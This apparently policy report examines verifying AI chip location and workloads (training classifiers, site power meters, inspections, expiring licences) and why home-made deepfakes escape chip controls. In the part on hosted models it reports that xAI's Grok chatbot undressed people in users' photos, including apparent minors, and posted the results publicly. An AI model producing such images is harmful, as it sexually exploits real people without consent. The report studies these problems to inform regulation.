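Some of the burden will fall on honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said that well-vetted customers there now face another layer of compliance on top of the new licence rules (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he would gladly install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped those customers get approval. A legitimate data centre may find it easier to prove where its chips are than to persuade an official to trust its paperwork.

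### Is tracking feasible and safe?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least on recent chips.

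The checks are less certain to withstand a determined opponent. The timing test can be trusted only while the secret key stays secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract it. They propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A wealthy state could probably defeat the current checks on some chips. Doing so for tens of thousands would be more expensive and more likely to leave traces, which is roughly the benefit CSET expects.

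The sharpest dispute is about backdoors, hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that NVIDIA denied its chips had any, using the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." NVIDIA also opposed adding them, because hackers could exploit them.

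Supporters of the act reply that location checks need none of these things. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The advocacy group says the bill forbids such mechanisms, but the quoted words only keep the government from using this law to demand a kill switch. They don't stop a company from adding one. The supporters are right on the technical point, because a server that times a reply records how long it took and which chip sent it, and this gives nobody control over the chip.

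A customer still has to trust that the software does only this. NVIDIA has open-sourced Fleet Intelligence, so outside engineers can inspect the code. That may reassure a bank in Kuala Lumpur more than it reassures the Chinese government. China later restricted imports of the H20, but it also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much the security worry influenced that decision.

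CSIS asks whether such measures will damage foreign trust in American technology. Buyers who dislike being tracked could turn to another supplier. They have few alternatives now, but this concern will become more serious if Huawei starts exporting its AI chips in quantity. Privacy seems a smaller problem, provided the checks reveal only a rough location, because a data centre that buys licensed chips has already given BIS its address.

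Even a perfectly engineered location check would not show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. NVIDIA found 86,000 of Megaspeed's GPUs where they were supposed to be, but those chips could have passed every location check even if Alibaba was using them.

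## Can anyone tell what the chips are computing?

A chip's location doesn't reveal its workload, because the same cluster can train a frontier model one month and serve a chatbot or forecast the weather the next.

Training and inference leave different physical traces. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems of data centres, notes that training typically keeps thousands of accelerators at or near full power for days or months. A chatbot's power use lacks this rhythm because requests arrive at random and the servers keep adding new ones to the batch. Training also takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference. Someone measuring these traces may be able to recognise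 training without reading the customer's data.

### What a cloud company can tell

Cloud companies already collect much of the data they would need to tell what a customer's chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, lists the number and type of chips a customer uses, the hours of use, the network layout, the power draw and the traffic between machines. The companies keep these records for billing and to detect fraud.

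Chip-hours alone put an upper limit on the size of a training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so a customer who has used only one million H100-hours can't have completed a run that large. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would total each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a first warning at 10%, a customer using 10,000 H100s would trigger the warning after 29 days.

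A popular chatbot would also trigger it, so the company then has to tell training from inference. Software can do this fairly well when nobody is trying to fool it. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training can be identified from nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. The 1,404 runs included training, chatbots, image generation, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier using these readings separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and taking the readings didn't measurably slow the chips. A rival method that relies on detailed profiling software adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time.

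The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. A cloud company with 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms, too many to investigate unless it first sets aside the small jobs by counting chip-hours.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. It learned to detect every disguise it had been trained on. Its detection rate was lowest, between 43% and 87%, against new disguises whose inventor had studied the classifier's inner workings. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging for large runs, although the biggest test used eight GPUs and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. A cloud company can also monitor only its own machines, so it may miss a run that a customer has split among several providers.

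### A power meter outside the operator's control

A company that owns its data centre has no cloud provider watching it. It also controls the software that reports its chips' activity, so a regulator who doesn't trust the company needs measurements from a source the company doesn't control.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electricity going into a single H200 and, from this alone, could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But fitting a laboratory probe to each of 100,000 chips would be impractical.

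A meter on the power supply of a whole building is more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for the once-a-second cycle in the meter's readings. The cycle's frequency varies during a run, partly because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the software tracks the changing frequency instead of searching for a fixed one. An ordinary meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough. In five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a training run.

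Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one reliably evaded the software over five minutes, and over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of the runs hidden this way. In small-scale tests, this method also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%, which would be hard for a developer with few chips to supply.

However, the recordings were simulated with a mathematical model of a data centre in which one job accounted for 90% of the AI hardware's peak power. A real site with many medium-sized jobs could be harder to interpret. The software also identifies training only by its rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle triggers false detections.

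Reinforcement learning is also a problem for all these methods. Much of its compute is inference, so a classifier may count a large part of such a run as ordinary chatbot traffic. Rahman and Tajdari don't list reinforcement learning among their main categories of training. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't reveal which model the developer was training, or on what data.

### Checking a developer's training record

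To learn that, an inspector needs evidence from inside the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an early DeepMind language model, proposed a way to get it without handing the developer's secrets to the inspector. It would work like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in control software briefly pauses the job and saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The copy stays in the owner's storage. The chip also records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy, which nobody can in practice reproduce from different data.
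2. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, with the training data in order, the settings, and versions of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of this record at first.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the record of the run that it came from. On a computer that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, the inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training. If the record is genuine, they should get nearly the same weights as the developer did. (Small hardware errors prevent an exact match.)
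5. Software on the same computer checks the record against the rules.

Those rules could concern total compute, the kind of training data, the share of reinforcement learning in training, or the finished model's score on a test. The power and usage measurements could not support rules like these.

The number of inspections is surprisingly small. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10^26 FLOP. A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run passed the limit, so Shavit considers runs that continue for at least another 10^26. At full speed, about 3,200 chips could do that extra work in a year, or 3.2% of the company's stock. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3% chance of holding the evidence, and

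chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − 0.03)^(number of chips inspected)

With 76 inspections spread over the year, the chance is 90%. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would require about 760, because a smaller run can be hidden among more chips. Shavit also estimated that the whole world would need 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

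The arithmetic is easy, but the scheme also depends on several things that aren't yet true. The register has to be nearly complete, but many older chips lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them. The chips' logging has to be secure, or at least any tampering has to be detectable. Shavit accepts that a government with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards.

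The biggest gap is in step 4, because nobody has proved that a developer couldn't invent a false record that passes the check. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the method when Shavit was writing, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed the method as needing research. Inspectors would have one advantage, since the developer must submit the record without knowing which tests they will run.

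Shavit also had no reliable way to distinguish training from climate modelling on a chip, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt until somebody found one. The newer classifiers might reduce that problem by helping a regulator decide which of the exempt chips to examine more closely.

### Licences that run out

Another approach is to stop chips from working without permission. Before introducing the Chip Security Act, co-sponsor Bill Foster told Reuters that it would direct regulators to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. The bill he and his colleagues introduced in May 2025 called only for a study of such licences.

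According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that he plans stricter legislation in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and somebody would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers, explained how offline licensing might work. The chip's owner gets a digitally signed licence that is valid for, say, six months. Each time the chip starts, it checks the signature and compares the expiry date with a clock that the owner can't change. If the licence has expired, the chip won't start. The method is called offline because the chip needs no permanent connection to the licence issuer. It does need a startup check that nobody can bypass, and Foster said he hadn't fully settled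 whether current NVIDIA chips have one.

Ansari describes another design, from the research organisation RAND, in which the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed after the expiry date. A design by the researcher James Petrie replaces the expiry date with an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. It would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to stop part of it. The circuits would need up to 40,000 transistors each, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100 in total.

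A licence of this kind doesn't show a regulator what a chip is computing, but it lets the regulator ask regularly and penalise a licence holder who doesn't answer. Foster gave the example of Elon Musk deciding to stop reporting on his chips, which officials could raise at the next renewal. If the bill covers chips inside the United States, as that example suggests, it would apply to the developer in Texas who needs no export licence.

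But with six months between renewals, a developer could start and finish a 90-day training run before the next one and report it afterwards, or not at all. Petrie's allowance is better for tracking large runs, because such a run would use it up and the developer would have to ask for more.

### Which of these exist

Ansari rates the mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. The table gives the ratings for those that concern how chips are used, along with the results of the newer tests.

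| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Deployable now | In everyday use for billing |
| Software that recognises training | Deployable if customers cooperate, near-term if they don't | Tested on nine NVIDIA GPU models, 98.2% accurate |
| Power meters for whole sites | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Meters are ordinary products; the new detection software has run only on simulated data |
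| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Established in other fields, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Signed reports from a chip about its own work | Needs research | A commercial feature of the H100, for one GPU at a time |
| Verified training records | Needs research | Published methods, none proved secure |
| Tamper-proof FLOP counters | Needs research | Designs, plus ordinary counters meant for debugging |
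| Licences that the chip enforces | Needs research | Circuit designs |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative | An idea |

Ansari's survey predates most of the tests in this section. In it, Ansari complained that nobody had systematically tried to fool the classifiers, and that no study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training by its power use. Later tests have partly closed both gaps.

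The mechanisms that depend on new hardware are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If the work began in 2027, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2035. By then, developers will probably be able to match today's leading models on far smaller clusters, so the hardware might arrive after it would have been most useful.

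Compute thresholds currently depend on developers to report their figures honestly. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Secrecy, security and power

Developers object to monitoring because their weights, data and methods are worth billions. The proposals take care to protect these. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain nothing about the model itself, and under Shavit's scheme the inspectors never see the raw record. But a power meter still reveals when a company begins a very large run, which competitors would like to know. Shavit also admits that it could be quite hard to maintain a computer that both sides trust with a developer's most valuable files. The objection seems strong against checking training records but fairly weak against counting chip-hours, which cloud companies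 do anyway.

NVIDIA has called kill switches "permanent flaws", Tom's Hardware reported. Supporters of location checks can answer that the checks don't turn chips off, but supporters of operating licences can't say the same, because the licences are meant to make it possible to stop a chip.

Under Foster's design, nobody sends a chip an order to shut down, so a hacker couldn't halt a running data centre with one message. Instead, the chip's licence expires, and the chip detects this when it next starts. But if the office that issues the licences made a mistake or came under attack, thousands of honest owners could lose the use of their chips within months. Before requiring such a system, a government should at least provide a grace period and a second way to renew.

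The most serious worry is that a president who controlled the licences could shut down a company for criticising the government, or threaten an ally's whole AI industry during a trade dispute. Ansari considers the political objection to remote shutdown more important than the technical ones, because many countries wouldn't accept that another state could disable their computers.

Foster shares this concern and says other free countries wouldn't accept the American president deciding alone. He proposes splitting the cryptographic key that signs the licences. If six countries each held a part and any four could issue a licence, no single country could grant or block one, and blocking a renewal would take three. This would protect France from Washington, but it would do less for a country outside the group, which would depend on the goodwill of six governments instead of one. Ansari notes that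 nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

A government could also use monitoring against its own citizens. Like Sastry and colleagues, Shavit would exempt personal computers from monitoring, and calls it "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds" to police how individuals use them.

### American rules or an international agreement

The United States could impose many of these measures by itself. BIS could make workload reports a condition of an export licence, and Congress could require American companies to build licence checks into their chips. This would be faster than negotiating a treaty, and most of the world's AI chips come from companies within reach of American law.

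But American rules wouldn't cover Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres, and could give Chinese companies another reason to buy them. China has already reacted badly to much milder measures. The Chinese officials who summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 also wanted to discuss American efforts to track chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China seems very unlikely to depend on chips that stop working unless Washington renews a licence. A one-sided scheme would also give China no information about what American developers were training, so it couldn't reassure either government that the other was holding back.

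Under an agreement, each country would let the other check its data centres. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles because it could be sure the United States was keeping to the same limits. An AI agreement could work the same way and include Huawei's chips from the start.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could halt training above a set amount of compute. The system combines chips that stop at a fixed number of FLOP, offline licences, a world register of chips and limits on production. The paper acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist yet and that some of the hardware isn't ready. Under the plan, experts would also lower the compute limit as training becomes more efficient. That seems unavoidable, but each reduction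 would bring more companies into the system and give governments a new reason to disagree.

Checking on another state is technically harder than checking on a company. A cloud customer can rewrite its own software, but a government can also take chips apart in a laboratory or pressure the firm that makes them. Ansari argues that no equipment can resist a determined state forever, so the aim should be equipment that reveals tampering, as with the IAEA's inspections. The survey also found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

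Two governments that wanted an agreement in the next few years would have to build it from simpler parts, such as declared data centres, inspectors and power meters that the inspectors bring. Kimpson and colleagues designed their method with this in mind, so inspectors don't have to trust the chip, the software or the staff. The United States and China would still have to agree which sites to declare, how much training to allow, and what to do when a meter detects a regular pattern in power use that the operator can't explain.

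## Why does making a deepfake on one graphics card escape chip controls?

Inspectors and power meters can detect a frontier training run because it fills a building. Adapting an existing image model to one person's face can take a single RTX 4090 about 15 minutes. The card draws 450 watts at full power, so the job uses about as much electricity as boiling a litre of water, which nobody outside the house would notice.

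### Why the job is so small

A deepfake maker can start with an image generator that someone else has already trained, and that training takes most of the computing power. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to an enormous number of captioned pictures, and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and a new caption and produce a new picture step by step. It can already draw faces, bodies, clothes and lighting for people in general, but it can't reliably draw a private person who wasn't in its training pictures. The deepfake maker only has to add that person's likeness.

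The usual way to add it is low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method for language models, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose one table of weights in the network has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning could change all of them. Low-rank adaptation adds the product of two thin tables instead:

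adapted table = original table + (1,000 × 4 table) × (4 × 1,000 table)

Multiplying the thin tables gives a full-size correction, but training sets only 8,000 numbers, less than 1% of the million. This limits how complicated the correction can be, but a simple one is enough to add one more face to a model that already draws faces. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. People can share the add-on as a small separate file, but it does nothing without the general model.

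The face-swapping programs of 2017, which gave deepfakes their name, had no such model to build on. Many used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The user trained one shared encoder and two decoders, one for each person. The encoder learned what the faces had in common, such as pose and expression, and each decoder learned one person's looks. To make the swap, the program passed the first person's encoded expression through the second person's decoder.

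Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe the tools of that decade as mainly generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another is trained to detect them. Some programs combined the two techniques. Both required the user to collect many pictures and often train for days, and the result worked only for those two people. Ding and colleagues add that the early tools required a lot of expertise and gave uneven results. These tools also ran on gaming cards, about five years before the first chip rule.

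Copying a voice can take even less work. A general speech model trained on thousands of speakers can imitate a new one from a short recording, often without any fine-tuning. Microsoft researchers did this with three seconds of speech in 2023. Video takes more computation because a clip's many frames must be consistent with one another, but Ding and colleagues report that people are now adapting open-weight video models just as they adapted image models.

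### Fifteen minutes or 48,000 years

An RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second in training. At 40% utilisation, 15 minutes of work comes to:

165 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 900 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^16 FLOP

| Job | Total FLOP | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an image model to one face | 6 × 10^16 | 15 minutes |
| Training the first Stable Diffusion | 7 × 10^22 | 32 years |
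| Reaching the threshold in some American laws | 10^26 | 48,000 years |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 450,000 years |

(The longer times ignore the card's limited memory. The Stable Diffusion figure assumes the same utilisation for the 150,000 hours on A100s that its developers reported.)

The 10^26 FLOP threshold is about 1.7 billion times the computation used for the deepfake job. The 15 minutes and the utilisation are both rough figures, but even if adapting the model took a hundred times as much computation, the threshold would still be about 17 million times larger.

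The second row suggests that monitoring the training of general models would also be an unreliable way to deal with deepfakes. By the chip-count formula, 22 H100s could have trained the first Stable Diffusion in 90 days. Newer image and video models probably took more, but a regulator looking only for frontier language models could miss the training of an image generator.

### Counting the models

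In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four out of five were low-rank adaptations. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model. They reached almost 2,400 in December.

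Tags can be wrong, so the researchers also checked a second sample by hand. It contained 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds. Based on names and descriptions, they judged that 2,083 of the variants were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Variants meant to depict a real person made up 29% of the Flux sample and 7% of the Stable Diffusion sample.

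Most of the popular targets were famous. Of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 46 depicted film and television actors, 25 musicians, 14 adult film performers and 13 internet personalities. But one person depicted by a model on the site had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, so they counted models that can make deepfakes, not the deepfakes themselves. Some users may have wanted a harmless picture of an actor. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and very few were tagged "nude", although the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. But the count also leaves out models that were kept private. Someone who makes a model of a classmate or a former partner has little reason to publish it, so the study is probably least informative about victims who aren't famous.

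Many of the uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures. The researchers took their other figures, 24 GB of memory and 15 minutes, from an online tutorial and didn't test them. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The most systematic counts of finished images cover child sexual abuse. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assess each image against UK law. Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that they identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the analysts recorded age and gender.

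Video has grown much faster. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports 3,443 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. According to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), the victims in the AI videos are often real children whom a viewer could recognise.

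Children themselves are reporting more suspected fakes. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these reports involved ordinary photo editing.

These figures partly depend on where the analysts search and how many children know about the service, so they are a poor guide to the total. But better searching is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443. An image doesn't usually reveal whether its maker used a home computer or a company's website, so nobody can tell from these counts how much of the abuse depends on gaming cards.

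### What a licence would have to catch

Suppose a man in Leeds buys a graphics card in a shop, downloads an image model and adapts it using photographs of a colleague. The criteria for deciding whether an export needs a licence hardly apply to him.

The graphics card may not be on the control list. The RTX 3090, for example, is not. NVIDIA released that card two years before the first chip rule, and it has 24 GB of memory and a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,300.

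The card's destination doesn't trigger the controls either. The card crossed a border on its way from an Asian factory, but BIS requires no licence or notice when a gaming card goes to an ordinary British retailer. The sale in Leeds isn't an export. The buyer downloaded the model over the internet and can send the pictures out the same way.

The shop that sells the graphics card doesn't check the buyer against any list, and it wouldn't find him if it did, because BIS's lists contain companies, military bodies and suspected smugglers. He bought the card for games, or could plausibly say so, so the seller doesn't know of any forbidden use. Even if the seller knew about the deepfake, BIS's end-use rules concern weapons, military intelligence and supercomputers, so they wouldn't cover using the card to humiliate a colleague.

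Chip controls can reveal frontier developers because they need many chips, but a person making a deepfake needs only one graphics card. The limit for rented chips in the November 2026 rule is equivalent to about 2,270 RTX 4090s. BIS could not solve this by lowering a compute threshold, because three hours of a demanding video game can use several times as much computation on the same card as making the deepfake did.

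### When a company runs the model

Many people who make deepfakes never run a model themselves. Ding and colleagues describe a multi-million-dollar business in "nudifier" apps, which turn an uploaded photograph of someone into a fake nude within minutes. General chatbots can also be used to do similar damage.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger.

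Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images Grok produced at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample. If the estimate is even roughly right, Grok produced several times as many such images in under two weeks as the IWF's analysts identified in half a year.

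Chip controls would not have helped here, even though the images came from a data centre, because xAI's accelerators were in the United States and needed no export licence. It mattered more that one company controlled the model, received every request and could change Grok's behaviour for all users at once.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to answer, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026). On 12 January Ofcom announced a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Cress and McMahon, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*, 2026). Within days X promised that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal (IT Brief UK, *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual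 imagery risk*, 2026). No regulator could get such a promise from the thousands of people who already have an open-weight model on their own computers.

Formal enforcement has been slower than the promise. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October, nine months after it began. The European Commission has also been investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle argues that this law should have helped prevent the episode, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Grok case suggests that Europe should enforce its existing rules, at least for large companies, since the obligations existed before the first image appeared.

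### What the law can reach

Legislators can make it a crime to prepare a model for abuse, to create an image with it, or to share the image. They can also require websites to remove the image. British law now does all of these to some extent.

Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in Britain, and the Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 extended the law to creating them or asking someone else to. The Act therefore applies to the man in Leeds even if he never shows the pictures to anyone. But the police would rarely hear of him unless he shared them, somebody found them, or officers seized his computer for another reason.

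Britain also makes it illegal to adapt or distribute an AI model designed to generate child abuse material, with up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Prosecutors can therefore act on the add-on file itself, without finding an image made with it. The government has also announced that designated AI companies and child safety organisations may test general models for this ability, Vigilance Security Magazine reports. Without such permission, testers would risk committing a crime whenever a model produced the material.

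In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. It doesn't punish someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Victims can report platforms that miss the deadline to the FTC, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

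The duty also covers copies of the image, according to FTC guidance that the Hays Post (2026) reprinted. Platforms can find copies by comparing digital fingerprints. Removal limits how far each picture spreads, which helps the victim a lot. But the victim has to discover the first image, and somebody who still has the model can make a new one with a different fingerprint in seconds.

American states have gone further, with mixed results. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several ban "creation" without making clear whether the creator is the user, the website that ran the model or the company that trained it. Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt and has no sympathy for such apps, thinks xAI is right that the law is far too broad and violates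 the constitutional protection of free speech. The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, too recently to judge it.

Most of these laws concern sexual images. The proposed NO FAKES Act is broader and would give Americans a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill apparently cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* mentions senators who worried about free speech but expected to settle those concerns before a full vote.

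### Labels on synthetic pictures

Developers can also mark synthetic media so that people can recognise it, either by hiding a pattern in the pixels, known as a watermark, or by attaching a signed record of where the file came from. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic media to use such techniques.

The company running a hosted service applies the watermark, and most users can't prevent it. With a downloaded model, the user may be able to remove the watermark, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. The signed record is even easier to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it. An unmarked picture could therefore be a photograph or a fake made on a home computer.

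Marks are most useful against deception, for instance when a news organisation signs its genuine footage so that viewers can tell it from an imitation. They do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, because a label saying "made with AI" doesn't undo the harm. Ding and colleagues note that the crude face swaps of the 2010s were extremely harmful to the women in them, although they were less realistic than today's.

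### Pressure on the companies in between

Even a home-made deepfake usually depends on companies. One hosted the general model, others may have hosted the add-on or the tutorial, and the maker needs somewhere to share the finished picture. Ding and colleagues list 11 kinds of technology that support this abuse, including app stores, search engines, advertising networks and payment processors. American state attorneys general have written to search engines and payment firms demanding action, and campaigners and city lawyers have targeted individual apps and sites.

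When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, the hosting sites loosely enforced their own rules. Hugging Face banned content that depicted people without their consent, yet the researchers found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but applied this rule mainly to the sample images on a model's page, so an uploader could publish a model that could make pornography as long as the samples showed the person fully dressed.

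Civitai was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material, and the researchers found no model on the site for photorealistic images of minors. A fairly small group of 2,804 people uploaded the site's celebrity models, and one of them uploaded 975. Civitai could have quickly banned the busiest uploaders.

In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban seems to have made most of them harder to find, though nobody knows how many went to private groups.

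Something similar happened in 2018, when Reddit banned its deepfake forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers. Ding and colleagues trace many of them to a new website for sexual deepfakes, where members traded videos and helped one another with the software. The site became the largest community of its kind, so the ban moved the activity and may even have concentrated it. The site shut down in May 2025, after seven years, because a supplier withdrew an essential service.

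Regulators have started to rely on these companies more. In September 2026 Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Such pressure works best on businesses that need customers, advertisers or card payments. It makes deepfakes harder to find, sell and share, and probably deters people who wouldn't put much effort into getting or making them. But someone who already has the general model, a set of photographs and a gaming card doesn't need those businesses again until he wants to show the result to someone else.

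## Could gaming cards be restricted too, or pooled to train a powerful model?

A government that wanted to stop home-made deepfakes by controlling hardware would have to restrict a mass-market product. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million graphics cards shipped in 2024. If a card lasts five years, well over 150 million are in use. Most belong to people who play games, but architects, video editors, students and university laboratories buy them too.

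Few gaming cards are as fast as the RTX 4090. About 1% of computers in surveys by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, have had one. Steam had 132 million monthly users in 2021, so there are probably more than a million RTX 4090s in homes. Slower cards also matter, because many can generate images.

The licensing system handles far smaller numbers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its notification scheme for the fastest gaming cards and some weaker data-centre chips in October 2023, it expected about 3,000 notices a year. If every buyer of a new graphics card had to file a half-hour form, the paperwork would take 17 million hours a year, the full-time work of more than 8,000 people. BIS could ask importers for the forms instead, but then it wouldn't learn who owned the cards.

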